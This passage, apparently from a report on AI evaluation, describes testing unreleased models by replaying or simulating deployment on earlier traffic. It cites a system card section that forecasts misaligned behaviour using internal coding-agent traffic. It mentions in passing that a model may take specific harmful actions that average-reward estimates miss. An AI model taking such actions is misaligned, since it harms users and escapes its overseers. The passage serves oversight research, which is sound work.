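Except in the case of Fable 5, these decisions came before a general release, when there was no public log for a backward estimate. Developers can still test an unreleased model on earlier traffic. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Like replay, this kind of simulation can reveal specific harmful actions that an estimate of average reward would miss.
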